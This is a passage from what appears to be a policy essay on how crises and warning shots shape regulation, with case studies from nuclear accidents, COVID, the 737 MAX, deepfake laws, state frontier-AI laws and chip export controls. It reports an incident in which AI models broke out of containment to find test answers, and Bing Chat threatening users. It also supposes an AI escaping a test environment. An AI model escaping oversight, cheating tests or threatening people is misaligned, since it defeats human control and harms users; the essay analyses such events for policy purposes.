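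That last connection suggests a more hopeful reading of the failures. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but people built things in response that were ready for use seven years later. It is unclear whether AI developers and governments will have that long.

### How rivals use the same event

A shock also gives opponents of a measure new arguments. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 'T Hart and McConnell, 2009) describes the "framing contests" that follow a crisis, in which governments and their critics promote competing accounts of what happened, who was to blame and what to learn from it. Both sides try to avoid blame and to advance the policies they already supported. Some treat the event as an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning, some as a threat to a sound policy that they must defend, and others as proof that the policy has failed.

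Governments can draw very different lessons from the same disaster, as they did after Fukushima. Germany, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months earlier, voted within four months of the accident to close them all by 2022. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail the use of nuclear power. Both governments recognised that the accident was serious and had access to the same technical reports.

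Honest people can disagree in this way. Suppose an AI system escapes from a test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage. Before the incident, two legislators each think there is a 50% chance that the industry's controls are weak. Both also think engineers would stop an escaped system in time in 40% of cases if controls were weak, and in 90% if they were strong.

They differ only in how surprising they find the escape. The first legislator thinks an escape has a 50% chance under weak controls and only a 10% chance under strong ones. After the event, that legislator's belief that controls are weak rises to

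$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 69\%.$$

The second legislator thinks escapes are equally likely either way, perhaps because testers deliberately push models to their limits. The only informative fact for this legislator is that the engineers stopped the system, and the same calculation with 0.5 in place of 0.1 gives about 31%. Both legislators have reasoned correctly, yet the same near miss has alarmed one and reassured the other.

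A near miss is especially easy to read as a success because nothing terrible happened. A disaster would be harder to read that way, but people would still argue about its cause. If an AI system contributed to a collapse in the banking network, the developer could blame the bank that installed it, the bank could blame the developer, and both could blame hackers. The cause of a pandemic would be even harder to establish, since a pathogen that somebody designed with a model's help might look no different from a natural one. The best evidence might be the developer's records of its users' conversations, if it had kept them and was willing to hand them over.

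A shock can also lead governments to speed up. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. Congress passed a large education bill within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An impressive or frightening Chinese AI system could well have the same effect today, because it would mainly make people more afraid of losing to China.

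### The dispute over AI warning shots

Wilkinson and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about what a crisis could do. They argue that four things determine whether it leads to lasting rules:

- how people frame the event
- whether somebody has the authority to act, and others accept it
- whether there are existing procedures for turning decisions into action
- whether the main parties' incentives are aligned well enough for the rules to last

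They think a crisis speeds up the use of existing procedures but rarely creates new ones. They believe a comprehensive agreement would be most likely after an economic or infrastructure crisis that hurt all the major powers about equally. They add that past crises have often produced rules, but not reliably good ones.

The four cases mostly support them. Chernobyl led to treaties quickly because the IAEA had a forum and draft guidelines, and the ozone negotiators had been working for three years before anyone reported the hole. But after Fukushima, governments had the same agency and more treaties to build on, and they still refused the costly step. Preparation seems to help governments act when they are already willing, but it is much less clear that it makes them willing.

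Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run. Few researchers do gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and no large industry depends on it. Soares argues that if governments could not jointly ban it even after a pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, they will not restrain AI, where the economic interests are enormous and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

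Several people replied to Soares that governments had responded strongly to other threats. They mentioned the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug and the American programme that helped former Soviet states to secure their weapons. One wrote that trying to influence British pandemic policy had felt easy and effective.

The pandemic is also a less decisive test than Soares suggests. Nobody has established whether it began with a laboratory accident, so the case for banning gain-of-function research lacked a clear cause to point to, unlike the case for action after Chernobyl. It is fairer to conclude that a warning shot may achieve little when its cause is disputed, which is still bad news if AI disasters are hard to trace. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) later acknowledged in *Will there be warning shots?* that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research,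 but they saw almost no international coordination.

In that essay, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any warning would lead people to the wrong remedy. They think a superintelligent system would not act so clumsily that people could stop it, so the warning would have to come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used a weaker system to design a pathogen, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor disaster could still lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government already wanted one. They compare this with the aftermath of the attacks of 2001, when American officials who already favoured invading Iraq were able to justify it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

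The nuclear cases fit this argument well. After Three Mile Island, regulators improved operator training, and after Chernobyl, governments agreed to warn one another. Each remedy addressed what had just gone wrong. The ozone treaty is the exception, because it dealt with a danger that was still mostly in the future and drew on years of scientific theory.

Others are more confident that the right event would convince people. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that it would be enough to catch a capable model acting against security measures in ways that only make sense as an attempt to escape. But it accepts that some versions would look more benign and persuade few people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was ambiguous in this way. OpenAI's models had broken out to find the answers to a test, so people could see the attack either as a loss of control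 or as an extreme attempt to cheat.

That attack met few of the five conditions. Its cause was clear, though only because OpenAI disclosed it. The known victims were companies, no international agency had a mandate to respond, and legislators had several rival bills instead of one ready solution. The main domestic result was a voluntary accord, which is less than Three Mile Island produced. The incident channel between the United States and China is the same kind of measure that governments adopted after Chernobyl, but without a treaty. There is no direct evidence that the attack led to it.

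The events of 2026 therefore support Soares on binding limits but not on the attitudes of the people who build AI. A commenter on his post cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Something close to that has since happened. The Hugging Face attack helped change Amodei's mind, and the *Pacing the Frontier* petition followed within days, though many of the signatories were probably worried already.

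Yudkowsky and Soares also expected people to get used to escapes, each slightly more competent than the last, until they were no longer news. This had not happened by September 2026, but a few months is too short to rule it out.

Some people think comparisons with past disasters understate how governments would react, because AI threatens the powerful themselves. Politicians could wait for a nuclear accident or an oil spill before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. If they came to believe that a single AI failure could kill everyone, they might treat it like the threat of war and act before a disaster.

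None of the four cases can test this, because none put national leaders in much danger. Nuclear weapons are a closer test. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing them, but they reached no agreement because the Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both leaders close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but both countries went on building missiles. Fear for their own survival may have made the leaders quicker to agree on limited measures, but it did not settle the larger dispute.

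A more severe warning is not necessarily more useful, either. An AI-assisted pandemic could leave governments no time to negotiate over AI, while developers in largely unaffected data centres kept training models. The four cases offer little evidence on this, since even Chernobyl overwhelmed only one government. The response to COVID-19 suggests that governments would still negotiate, but slowly. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025, without the United States and with the rules for sharing pathogens still unsettled. A similar delay could make a limit on training come too late to work, though it could be harmless for a reporting rule.

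*Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful warning before a catastrophe, which would make preparing for a warning pointless. It considers that assumption weaker now, but says almost nobody is working out how to respond to a warning, especially an ambiguous one. The four cases suggest that an ambiguous warning would help most with measures that rival governments already want and can adopt without giving up much. A warning with an unclear cause, or one that mostly harmed one country, would probably do very little to bring about a worldwide slowdown.

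## Actions on which governments agreed quickly

Governments have sometimes acted together much faster than they did after Chernobyl. In March 2020, most rich countries closed their schools and cancelled public events within about two weeks, without a treaty. A year earlier, aviation authorities around the world had grounded one model of airliner in about a week. Governments have also moved quickly on a few AI problems, though seldom on the dangers of frontier models.

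### School closures and grounded planes

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It uses a University of Oxford database that recorded governments' measures day by day. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March. The countries differed widely in their hospitals, populations and number of people already infected, so need alone does not easily explain why they acted at about the same time.

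The researchers then estimated what made a country act sooner. Their model follows each country from its first confirmed case and estimates the chance that it will adopt a measure on a given day if it hasn't done so already. Each additional country in the same region that had adopted the measure raised that chance by about 32%. With five such neighbours, the chance was about

$$1.32^5 \approx 4$$

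times as high. A country's own death rate predicted its timing poorly. Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments copied one another, partly because a leader who acts along with the neighbours is safe from the charge of acting late.

Some of the apparent copying may have other causes. The model counts time from each country's first case, so news that alarmed every government in the same week could produce a similar pattern. Allowing for the World Health Organization's pandemic announcement of 11 March did not change the main results, which makes this explanation less likely. But neighbouring countries also tend to catch a virus from one another, and deaths lag behind infections, so part of the 32% probably reflects a shared outbreak.

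More democratic countries acted more slowly but responded more to their neighbours. A country that scored nine points higher than another on a 100-point index of electoral democracy adopted measures at about 57% of the other's rate, although this estimate was only just statistically significant. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a research review, includes a study of 152 countries that found no clear link between democracy and speed.

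Governments converged on particular measures but not on a whole strategy. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave* compares about 50 countries. More than 90% of them closed schools, closed borders and cancelled mass events, but only half imposed a nationwide lockdown.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX took even less time. The table gives the sequence in March 2019.

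| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 11 March | China grounds its 96 planes, about a quarter of those in service; Indonesia follows nine hours later; the US regulator says it has no evidence to justify action |
| 12 March | More than 20 authorities follow, including those of Australia, Britain, India, Singapore and the European Union; Canada's transport minister calls a grounding premature |
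| 13 March | Canada changes its mind after receiving new information, and the United States and more than 30 others also act |
| 18 March | The last of the 387 planes is on the ground |

Each authority could ban the plane from its own airspace without anyone else's consent, and the ban protected people there even if no other country joined. The United States had the most reason to hold out, since Boeing is American, but it could not stop the others. By the time it grounded the plane, China, India, Europe and Canada had all done so.

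The response was quick only if measured from the second crash. The first, of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people, and investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software. No authority grounded the plane at that point. The American order to ground it came about four and a half months after the first crash, when the second had already happened.

### Sexual images made without consent

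The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, whose talks on AI safety stalled the following year.

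The bill had advantages that their later effort lacked. Its campaigners included a high school student whose schoolmate had used AI to make fake images of her when she was 14. Nearly every state already had a law on the subject, including 30 whose laws explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, more than 120 organisations supported the bill, including Meta, Google, TikTok and X, which would have to obey it.

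These advantages had not been enough the year before. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in the previous Congress, but House Republican leaders never brought it to a vote (Deseret News, 2025). The problem and the remedy were the same in 2025. The most obvious difference was that Trump and the first lady, Melania Trump, now pushed for the bill.

In May 2025, users of the social network X were already getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, but the practice surged and drew wide attention only in late December. AI Forensics, a European organisation, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok had generated over eight days. More than half of the images of people showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similarly little clothing, according to Harvey (2026), in *Musk’s Grok blocked by Indonesia, Malaysia over sexualized images in world first*.

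Indonesia blocked Grok over sexualised deepfakes on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so a day later. On 12 January Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and the British government said it would criminalise supplying tools for creating such images, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia and Indonesia Become the First Countries to Block Musk’s Grok* (2026). India ordered X to act, and the European Commission told it to preserve documents. Geo News' *Grok temporarily banned in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexualised deepfakes* reported that the Trump administration remained silent.

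Governments could react quickly partly because they already had relevant laws. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) that making sexual images of children is illegal almost everywhere. Indonesia and Malaysia also have strict laws against pornography in general. But most governments did not ban Grok. *Will the UK ban Grok?* (Mata, 2026) listed only two countries that had done so by then.

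### Three similar state laws and one failure

California, New York and Illinois adopted much the same law on frontier AI within about nine months. All three apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They also define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

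| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report before releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
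| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about when incident reporting starts in Illinois. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 2028, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists only the framework and the audits for that year.

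The later laws were easier to pass because they copied earlier ones. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California can use much of it in Illinois, so complying with the second and third laws takes less work than complying with the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Inaction in Congress also helped. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

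The states agreed first on the requirements that were least demanding for developers. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. New York passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audits despite objections from the trade group TechNet, though legislators delayed them by a year.

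Utah's HB 286 used the same two thresholds. It would have required a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children might use. California and New York had already provided a model, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

The White House has no vote in Utah's legislature, so its influence must have come from the consequences that Republican senators expected if they defied it. Voters do not seem to have shared the White House's view. In June the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported, although the vote was not a referendum on AI.

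### Chip controls after a scandal

In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China some advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. Under its new rule, officials review each licence application individually instead of starting from a presumption of refusal, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). That same month, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The bill would have let Congress block such licences, but it then stalled for most of the year.

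In Lau and colleagues' account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. US officials suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Megaspeed was already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues write that the story broke on 29 October, Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump lobbied its members.

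The Commerce Department acted on 16 November under powers it already had. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department's new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that would give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. The rule is so detailed that officials had probably begun work on it before the scandal.

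Congress took longer, and by 4 December it had not finished. Party leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. One of the bills would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. The second would require exported chips to be trackable, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators had softened the equipment bill slightly, so that foreign suppliers would need permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from servicing them. The final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

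A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, had failed in 2025. It would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. A year later Nvidia was politically weaker and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there in three months from less advanced chips. Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so accepting the new ban was a smaller concession for him.

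### Which conditions recur

The table compares these cases on six conditions that might explain quick agreement. The ratings are rough judgements. The last three cases are failures.

| Case | One obvious measure | Existing legal powers | Known victims or culprit | Low cost to those who can block | Easy to reverse | First mover to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic closures, 2020 | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
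| 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside the US | Yes | Yes |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blocks on Grok, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three state AI laws, 2025–26 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Commerce chip rule, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip bills, 2026 (pending) | Partly | No | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
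| Take It Down bill, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gain AI Act, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Comparing each failure with its closest success is more informative than counting the entries. The House ignored the Take It Down bill in 2024 and passed it almost unanimously in 2025. Utah rejected a law much like the one Illinois adopted, and Congress dropped one chip measure a year before its leaders accepted three. In each pair, the main difference was the attitude of somebody who could stop the measure. This fits veto player theory, though the explanation is partly circular, like the condition of aligned interests in the nuclear and ozone cases. Some evidence is independent of the outcomes, since technology companies endorsed the Take It Down bill before the House voted, and the White House wrote to Utah before the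 bill there died.

The pandemic closures show that governments can agree quickly even on enormously expensive measures. Leaders accepted the closures because they expected doing nothing to hurt them more. Legislators rarely face that pressure over AI, since few of them expect voters to blame them within weeks for not passing a law.

Existing powers seem to affect how quickly a measure is adopted more than whether it is adopted. Officials who already had the authority grounded planes, blocked Grok and issued the chip rule within days or weeks. The Take It Down Act, which had failed the year before, took about three months from Senate passage to signature, and the chip bills were pending for more than ten months after the first committee vote. Measures that used existing powers were also easy to reverse, so these cases can't show whether the existing powers or the ease of reversal mattered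 more.

The other conditions help but are neither necessary nor sufficient. The state laws passed without a known victim, while the Take It Down bill failed in 2024 even though there were known victims. Utah had two states to copy. The table covers ten cases, most of them famous because governments acted quickly, so it is better for finding weak points in a proposal than for estimating its chances.

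### Whether the quick measures worked

The pandemic closures probably saved lives, but more in some countries than in others, so a government that copied its neighbour could not count on the same result. *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* (Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues) found that government measures slowed the growth in deaths and lowered the peak. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries and estimated that such measures worked much better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France.

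Sebhatu and colleagues warn that copying may also have led some countries to lock down too early or too late. According to *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19*, countries with better-prepared health systems waited longer to close their schools, and school closures were not a top priority in the World Health Organization's advice. When countries quickly adopt the same policy, it is also harder to evaluate, because there are few countries doing something else at the same time to compare them with.

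Governments were right to ground the 737 MAX, since a fault in the plane had caused two crashes. They took far longer to lift the ban than to impose it. The American order lasted about 20 months, and China's remained in force until January 2023.

The evidence on the AI measures is weaker. X responded to the outcry over Grok by limiting some image generation to paying users, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem persisted. The Take It Down Act led to its first conviction in April 2026, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law, creating national framework*, but the conviction is little evidence of how many images platforms have removed. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had called the law a "missed opportunity" to help victims,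 K-12 Dive reported.

California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to judge its effect on safety. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. The three states may have quickly agreed on a duty that a careless company can meet through paperwork alone.

Export controls show the danger of haste most clearly. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress quickly put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. A former congressman who voted for the change writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. Congress did not let the president relax the controls until 2013.

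He thinks the new chip bills will have a similar effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls may not have caused that increase, since China's government also wants domestic chips and Huawei might have grown anyway. Even if China's chip industry does become stronger in future, the controls could still slow its AI developers now. But the satellite case shows that near-unanimous agreement among legislators is weak evidence that they have foreseen how others will respond.

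### Disclosure, testing and a slowdown

The same conditions give quite different prospects for three of the proposed AI measures.

| Condition | Disclosure | Testing before release | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious measure | Yes, the three-state template | Partly; who tests, and for what, is in dispute | No agreed limit |
| Existing legal powers | In three states | Some, such as export controls | Hardly any |
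| Known victims or culprit | No | A specific model, if it fails | No |
| Low cost to those who can block | Mostly | Depends on the delay | No |
| Easy to reverse | Mostly | Yes, while the developer still holds the model | Partly; a lost lead may not return |
| First mover to copy | California | The informal American checks of 2026 | None |

Disclosure therefore has the best chance of spreading quickly. More states could adopt it without waiting for Congress, and Connecticut has already copied the thresholds and whistleblower protections from California's law. The main obstacles are White House pressure, as in Utah, and a federal law that displaces state rules.

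Governments would probably be slower to adopt a general duty to test AI models, but they could decide quickly about a single model that failed a test. As with the 737 MAX, officials would have to decide whether a particular product was safe enough to use. They might still disagree, because a model that fails a test may not have harmed anyone, whereas the two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The developer could also argue that the test was unrealistic.

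An AI slowdown meets almost none of the conditions, and each country that joins could make others less likely to follow. A country that closed its schools or grounded an aircraft model got some protection even if it acted alone, and each country that joined made the rest look slow. In an AI slowdown, the first country to act gives up part of its lead. Each additional country that joins increases what another could gain by staying out, unless that country also fears the AI it might build.

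The measures that are easiest to agree on may do little about the dangers that worry people most. Governments agree easily on disclosure partly because it leaves every decision about a model to its developer. That may be enough if the developer is competent and mainly needs outside scrutiny, but it will not stop a developer that publishes a sound framework and then takes a risk anyway. Chip controls mostly burden a rival country and a few suppliers, and they do nothing to make an American model safer.

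In early December, Trump signed the energy and data-centre bill that had been moving through Congress since the election, and praised its bipartisan support. According to the Associated Press's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the law makes AI companies responsible for the extra electricity their data centres need, so that households do not pay for it. The White House also expects the law to speed up construction of the data centres.

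## Waiting, deciding in advance and acting without agreement

Congress took about 15 years to loosen the satellite export rules it had rushed through in 1998, so a legislator who doubts an AI measure has a good reason to wait. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem of when to act in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily control a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

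In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites this dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for binding rules in 2023 and 2024. The company already thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own. But it did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, and it feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the worst risks.

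The EU's AI Act nearly became law without rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, contained none. Legislators had time to add some only because they took about three years to agree.

### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, in which case it would cause harm costing 100. A measure that costs 10 will certainly prevent the harm if governments adopt it now. If they wait a year, they will learn whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a probability $q$ that it will be too late to act.

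If the danger is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, governments either pay 10 for the measure a year late or lose 100. On average, waiting costs

$$0.2\,[100q + 10(1-q)] = 2 + 18q,$$

which is less than 10 only if $q$ is below about 0.44, or 44%.

Two legislators who agree on every number except $q$ can still disagree about waiting. One who puts $q$ at 10% expects a loss of 3.8 from waiting, while one who puts it at 60% expects a loss of 12.8. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a low $q$ because they expect AI to spread gradually, while Scher and colleagues would choose a high one because they think nobody can predict which model will be the first dangerous one.

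The table shows how the break-even point moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if $q$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| The measure costs 2 | 8% |
| The measure costs 20 | 100% |
| The harm would cost 1,000 | 4% |
| The danger has a 50% chance of being real | 11% |
| The early measure has a 40% chance of failing, and nobody can correct it | 89% |

Delay is hard to justify if a measure is cheap, as disclosure is, or if it addresses a danger as large as human extinction. Waiting makes more sense if a measure is expensive or legislators do not know whether it would work. There are reasons both to pursue and to postpone a worldwide halt to frontier training, which would address the largest possible harm but would be very expensive and has no precedent.

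Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Suppose that in the last row governments could fix the faulty measure after a year for another 10, unless it was already too late. The break-even point would fall from 89% to 81%. Being able to correct a mistake therefore helps, but much less than getting the measure right.

The value of $q$ also depends on the measure. It is close to 100% for a rule against publishing the weights of a model that is about to be released, because no later law can recall them once they are published. It is much lower for an incident-reporting rule, which would still be useful if it were adopted a year late.

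### Whether waiting produces evidence

The example assumes that governments learn the truth by waiting. If they learn nothing, those that have escaped the harm so far face the same choice and still pay 10. Waiting then costs $10 + 18q$ on average, which is never better than acting at once. The case for delay therefore depends on someone gathering evidence in the meantime.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for evidence can stop governments from collecting it. The paper quotes several such demands from 2024. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's stricter AI bill, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood how AI's risks differed from those of other computer systems.

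Developers hold much of the missing evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

Industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation before. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements next to a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance does not show that the letter was wrong, because people also ask for evidence for good reasons, and some warnings turn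 out to be wrong.

The two sides are closer than this comparison suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Casper and colleagues criticise, calls for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments identify and study AI risks, and most of these would commit governments to little. A legislator could, without contradiction, support disclosure now and ask for more evidence before voting for a ban.

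By June 2026, Amodei thought that Claude Mythos had made AI's power and risks "undeniable". The model was strong evidence about cyberattacks but weaker evidence about whether a future system will escape human control, so people waiting for proof of that larger danger could reasonably say they had not seen it. The new state laws will not provide that proof soon. Illinois officials do not have to publish their first summary of incident reports until January 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

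### How long a law takes

The table shows how long several AI laws have taken, or will take, to reach the point where their main duties apply.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties apply | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, with fines a year later | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
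| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months |
| Illinois's audit duty | Before 2026 vote | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months from signature alone |

The EU postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses of AI, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The delay came into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied.

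Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement merely bought the EU time. Legal 500 notes that the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension. But the original dates did not depend on the standards either, and the EU still postponed them. The postponement matters less for frontier models, because the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

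New York's RAISE Act took longer to be signed than to pass the legislature. The bill reached the state Senate on 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, 11 weeks later, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the governor did not sign it until 19 December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Amendments the following month reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

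Amodei argues that AI develops too quickly for this process. He writes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks the steps policymakers were taking by June 2026 were at least a year behind.

A rough calculation supports him. The coding tasks that AI agents could reliably finish at least tripled in length in the year to February 2026. At that rate, the models available when New York's law takes effect will handle tasks about

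$$3^{21/12} \approx 7$$

times as long as those available when legislators first saw the bill. Longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger, though, and some laws age better than others. A duty to assess whatever model a company is about to release stays useful as models improve, while a list of specific tests soon goes out of date.

### Promising now to act later

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated event or test result occurs. Holden Karnofsky called these promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from easily getting this help, delaying the release if necessary.

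People can sign such a promise without agreeing on how likely the danger is. If a pause would cost a company 50 units and its executives think there is a 2% chance that the trigger will occur, they expect the promise to cost 1 unit. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% may value the same promise almost as much as an immediate rule.

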